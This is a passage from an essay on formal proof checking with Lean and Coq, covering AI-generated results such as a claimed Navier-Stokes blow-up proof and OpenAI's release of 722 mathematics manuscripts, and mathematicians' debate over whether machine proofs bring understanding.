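Appel and Haken's programs could still have contained a mistake. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research removed most of that worry by finishing a formal proof of the whole theorem, including the part once done by hand. He had done some of the work with Benjamin Werner. He used Coq, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks proofs written in a precise language. Many mathematicians now use another proof assistant, Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, according to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it.

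Here is a complete Lean proof in two lines:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any two statements p and q, a proof h of "p and q" (written "p ∧ q") can be turned into a proof of "q and p". The second line builds that proof by putting the right half of h, which proves q, before the left half, which proves p. If someone typed the halves in the other order, Lean would reject the proof because the first half has to prove q, not p.

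A small program called the *kernel* decides whether Lean accepts a proof. It applies the same fixed rules to each step, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Gonthier's proof in Coq is tens of thousands of lines long, and Coq's kernel checked it in the same way. Anyone who trusts the kernel can therefore accept the theorem without reading the proof.

The kernel still runs on a physical machine that might malfunction, as Tymoczko could point out, but people can rerun the check on other machines and with separately written kernels. That leaves much less doubt than there is about a program that two people wrote for one problem in the 1970s.

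### What people still have to check

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. Suppose someone writing this in Lean typed "p is prime *or* p + 2 is prime". That statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, so Lean would accept a proof of it. Only a person who read the statement carefully would notice that it wasn't the twin prime conjecture.

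Definitions cause the same problem, because a theorem about "fluids" applies to real fluids only if the definition of a fluid is right. Readers also have to check that the author hasn't added a convenient axiom or used the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. Software can easily do both of these checks, but someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions, which is still far less work than reading the proof.

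A formal proof may also differ from the argument that it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the following argument into Lean:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)², so it is never negative when x ≥ −1.

The conclusion is true, but the factorisation is wrong. At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which the model used in its Lean proof, and Lean accepted that proof. A reader who knew only that the proof had been accepted might believe the original argument was sound.

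### The Navier–Stokes proof

This problem soon arose with a much more important theorem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. For a fluid whose density is constant and equal to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether it can break down.

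OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an unreleased model had found a flow that breaks down. About 10,000 copies of the model, working together, reached the result in about 88 hours. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins faster without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. It is easy to write down a flow that breaks down and use the equation to calculate the force it would need, but that force normally becomes infinite too. For the force to stay smooth, the other terms in the equation have to become enormous and still cancel almost exactly.

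The official problem allows an outside force in two of its four versions, and OpenAI says it has settled both. But a fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest, so the result doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats that decision as a sign of how the company rates its own claim, but that is a guess about motives.

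Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians broadly agreed the theorem was correct. They believed it mainly because OpenAI had also published a Lean proof, which GPT-6 Astra had written and checked in 17 hours. Few had got far with the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, complained that the paper didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine.

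In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that they don't match. At one point the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, whereas the Lean proof uses five, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere the two give different bounds on an effect of the pressure, using different arguments. These differences don't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, one of Bastounis's two colleagues, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

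So there is still good reason to believe the theorem, but less reason than before to believe every step of the paper. This is awkward because the paper is the version people were supposed to learn from.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully into a formal language. They show that resolving the ambiguities in these texts is in general even harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. The result is about all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one paper with one Lean proof, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

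### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. One manuscript is about multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps, and the best previous methods took about n^2.37 for very large n. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, lists a new bound of n^2.25, though the method isn't practical yet.

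About 42 per cent of the collection's main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data rather than polished papers and warns that some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof, and Lean's kernel catches errors of this kind. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct arguments or clarify conditions.

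Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects mathematicians' reactions to the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than slop would. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas thought the release began a new era.

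Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. These failures don't affect whether a result with a Lean proof is true, but they matter a good deal for the other results, because a reader who can't check a proof has to judge it by how often the model writes convincing proofs that are wrong.

OpenAI has since announced more results, and outsiders can't check all of them. On 26 October it said that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve. OpenAI published that proof. Inc. Russia reports that it comes with a Lean version and that three specialists are studying it, including two who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI also said that the model had proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. It is withholding that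 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. For now, outsiders have only the company's word that the proof works, much as the Martians in Tymoczko's example had only Simon's word for his results.

### What mathematicians want besides truth

James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that what mattered in the Navier–Stokes problem was "the human understanding behind it", not only the answer. In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston had likewise argued that mathematicians should measure progress by how far they advance people's understanding of mathematics, not by counting theorems. He thought people argued over Appel and Haken's proof mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true and the proof didn't help them, rather than because they doubted the theorem.

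Thurston used the derivative to illustrate what he meant. One can think of it as a rate of change, as the slope of a tangent, or as what a curve looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. The definitions are logically equivalent, but someone who knows several of them can solve problems that someone who knows only one cannot. A Lean proof can use any of them without giving its reader a way to think about derivatives.

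Thurston also described what happened when he produced theorems faster than other people could absorb them. In the 1970s he proved a series of strong results about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the field, and some were advising students not to enter it. Thurston thought they left because his papers had given the results without the ways of thinking behind them, and because other people had lost the chance to earn credit for discoveries, even though there were still problems to solve. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas, and that field grew.

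This is one man's account of his own career, and mathematicians might have lost interest in foliations anyway. But it gives them a reason to worry about hundreds of results being released on one day. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics described the release as a show of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

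### Can understanding wait?

One reply is that a proof nobody understands is still better than no proof, because people can study it afterwards. NPR quotes Gómez-Serrano as expecting the Navier–Stokes paper to help the field after "some serious re-writing". In 1996 a program by William McCune solved an algebra problem that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. The program's proof was short but baffling, and within a few years mathematicians had rewritten it so that people could follow it.

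Fifty years after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by computer, mathematicians have a shorter list of arrangements to check and a formal proof, but still no proof that a person can follow without a computer. Perhaps none exists. Some theorems may be true only because a great many separate cases happen to work out, in which case there would be little to understand beyond the cases themselves.

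Checking a proof by computer used to help mathematicians understand it. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked Lean users to check a difficult proof by him and Dustin Clausen. A team spent about a year and a half writing the Lean code, and Scholze said their work helped him see why the argument succeeded. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code for the Navier–Stokes proof, so mathematicians were certain of the result sooner but missed what they might have learned by writing the code themselves.

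People also need time and a reason to do the work. If one specialist took three months to digest each of the 372 families, the whole collection would take 93 years of work, which a few hundred people could manage between them. But they would have to be the right specialists, and universities give more credit for proving a theorem than for explaining someone else's. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which OpenAI consulted, has asked for money to be set aside for this work. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences. The advisory group also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that mathematicians can't use.

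Machines might explain the proofs instead. A model that found a proof could write a better introduction to it, answer questions, and work through easier cases with a student. A kernel can check whether a proof is correct, but no similar program can check whether an explanation is good. Models also cannot yet reliably assess one another's work. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in The Conversation's *“Matematicalipse”?* that she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results in the collection, and its reply described the result as a serious hallucination. Without a formal proof or a specialist's verdict, a reader cannot tell which of the two models is wrong.

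A mathematician can test an explanation by trying to use it. If she has understood why the vortex breaks down, she should be able to say roughly what would happen if the fluid were more viscous, or adapt the argument to a different equation. If she can only repeat what the model told her, she is like a student who has memorized a definition. Even if the model understood the proof perfectly, that would matter to Thurston only if it could pass some of that understanding on to her.

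Not everyone who uses a theorem needs to understand its proof. Hundreds of papers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and if the disproof is correct, the researchers who wrote them can no longer rely on the hypothesis, whether or not they follow the argument. They will need to understand the disproof only if they want to know what to assume instead.
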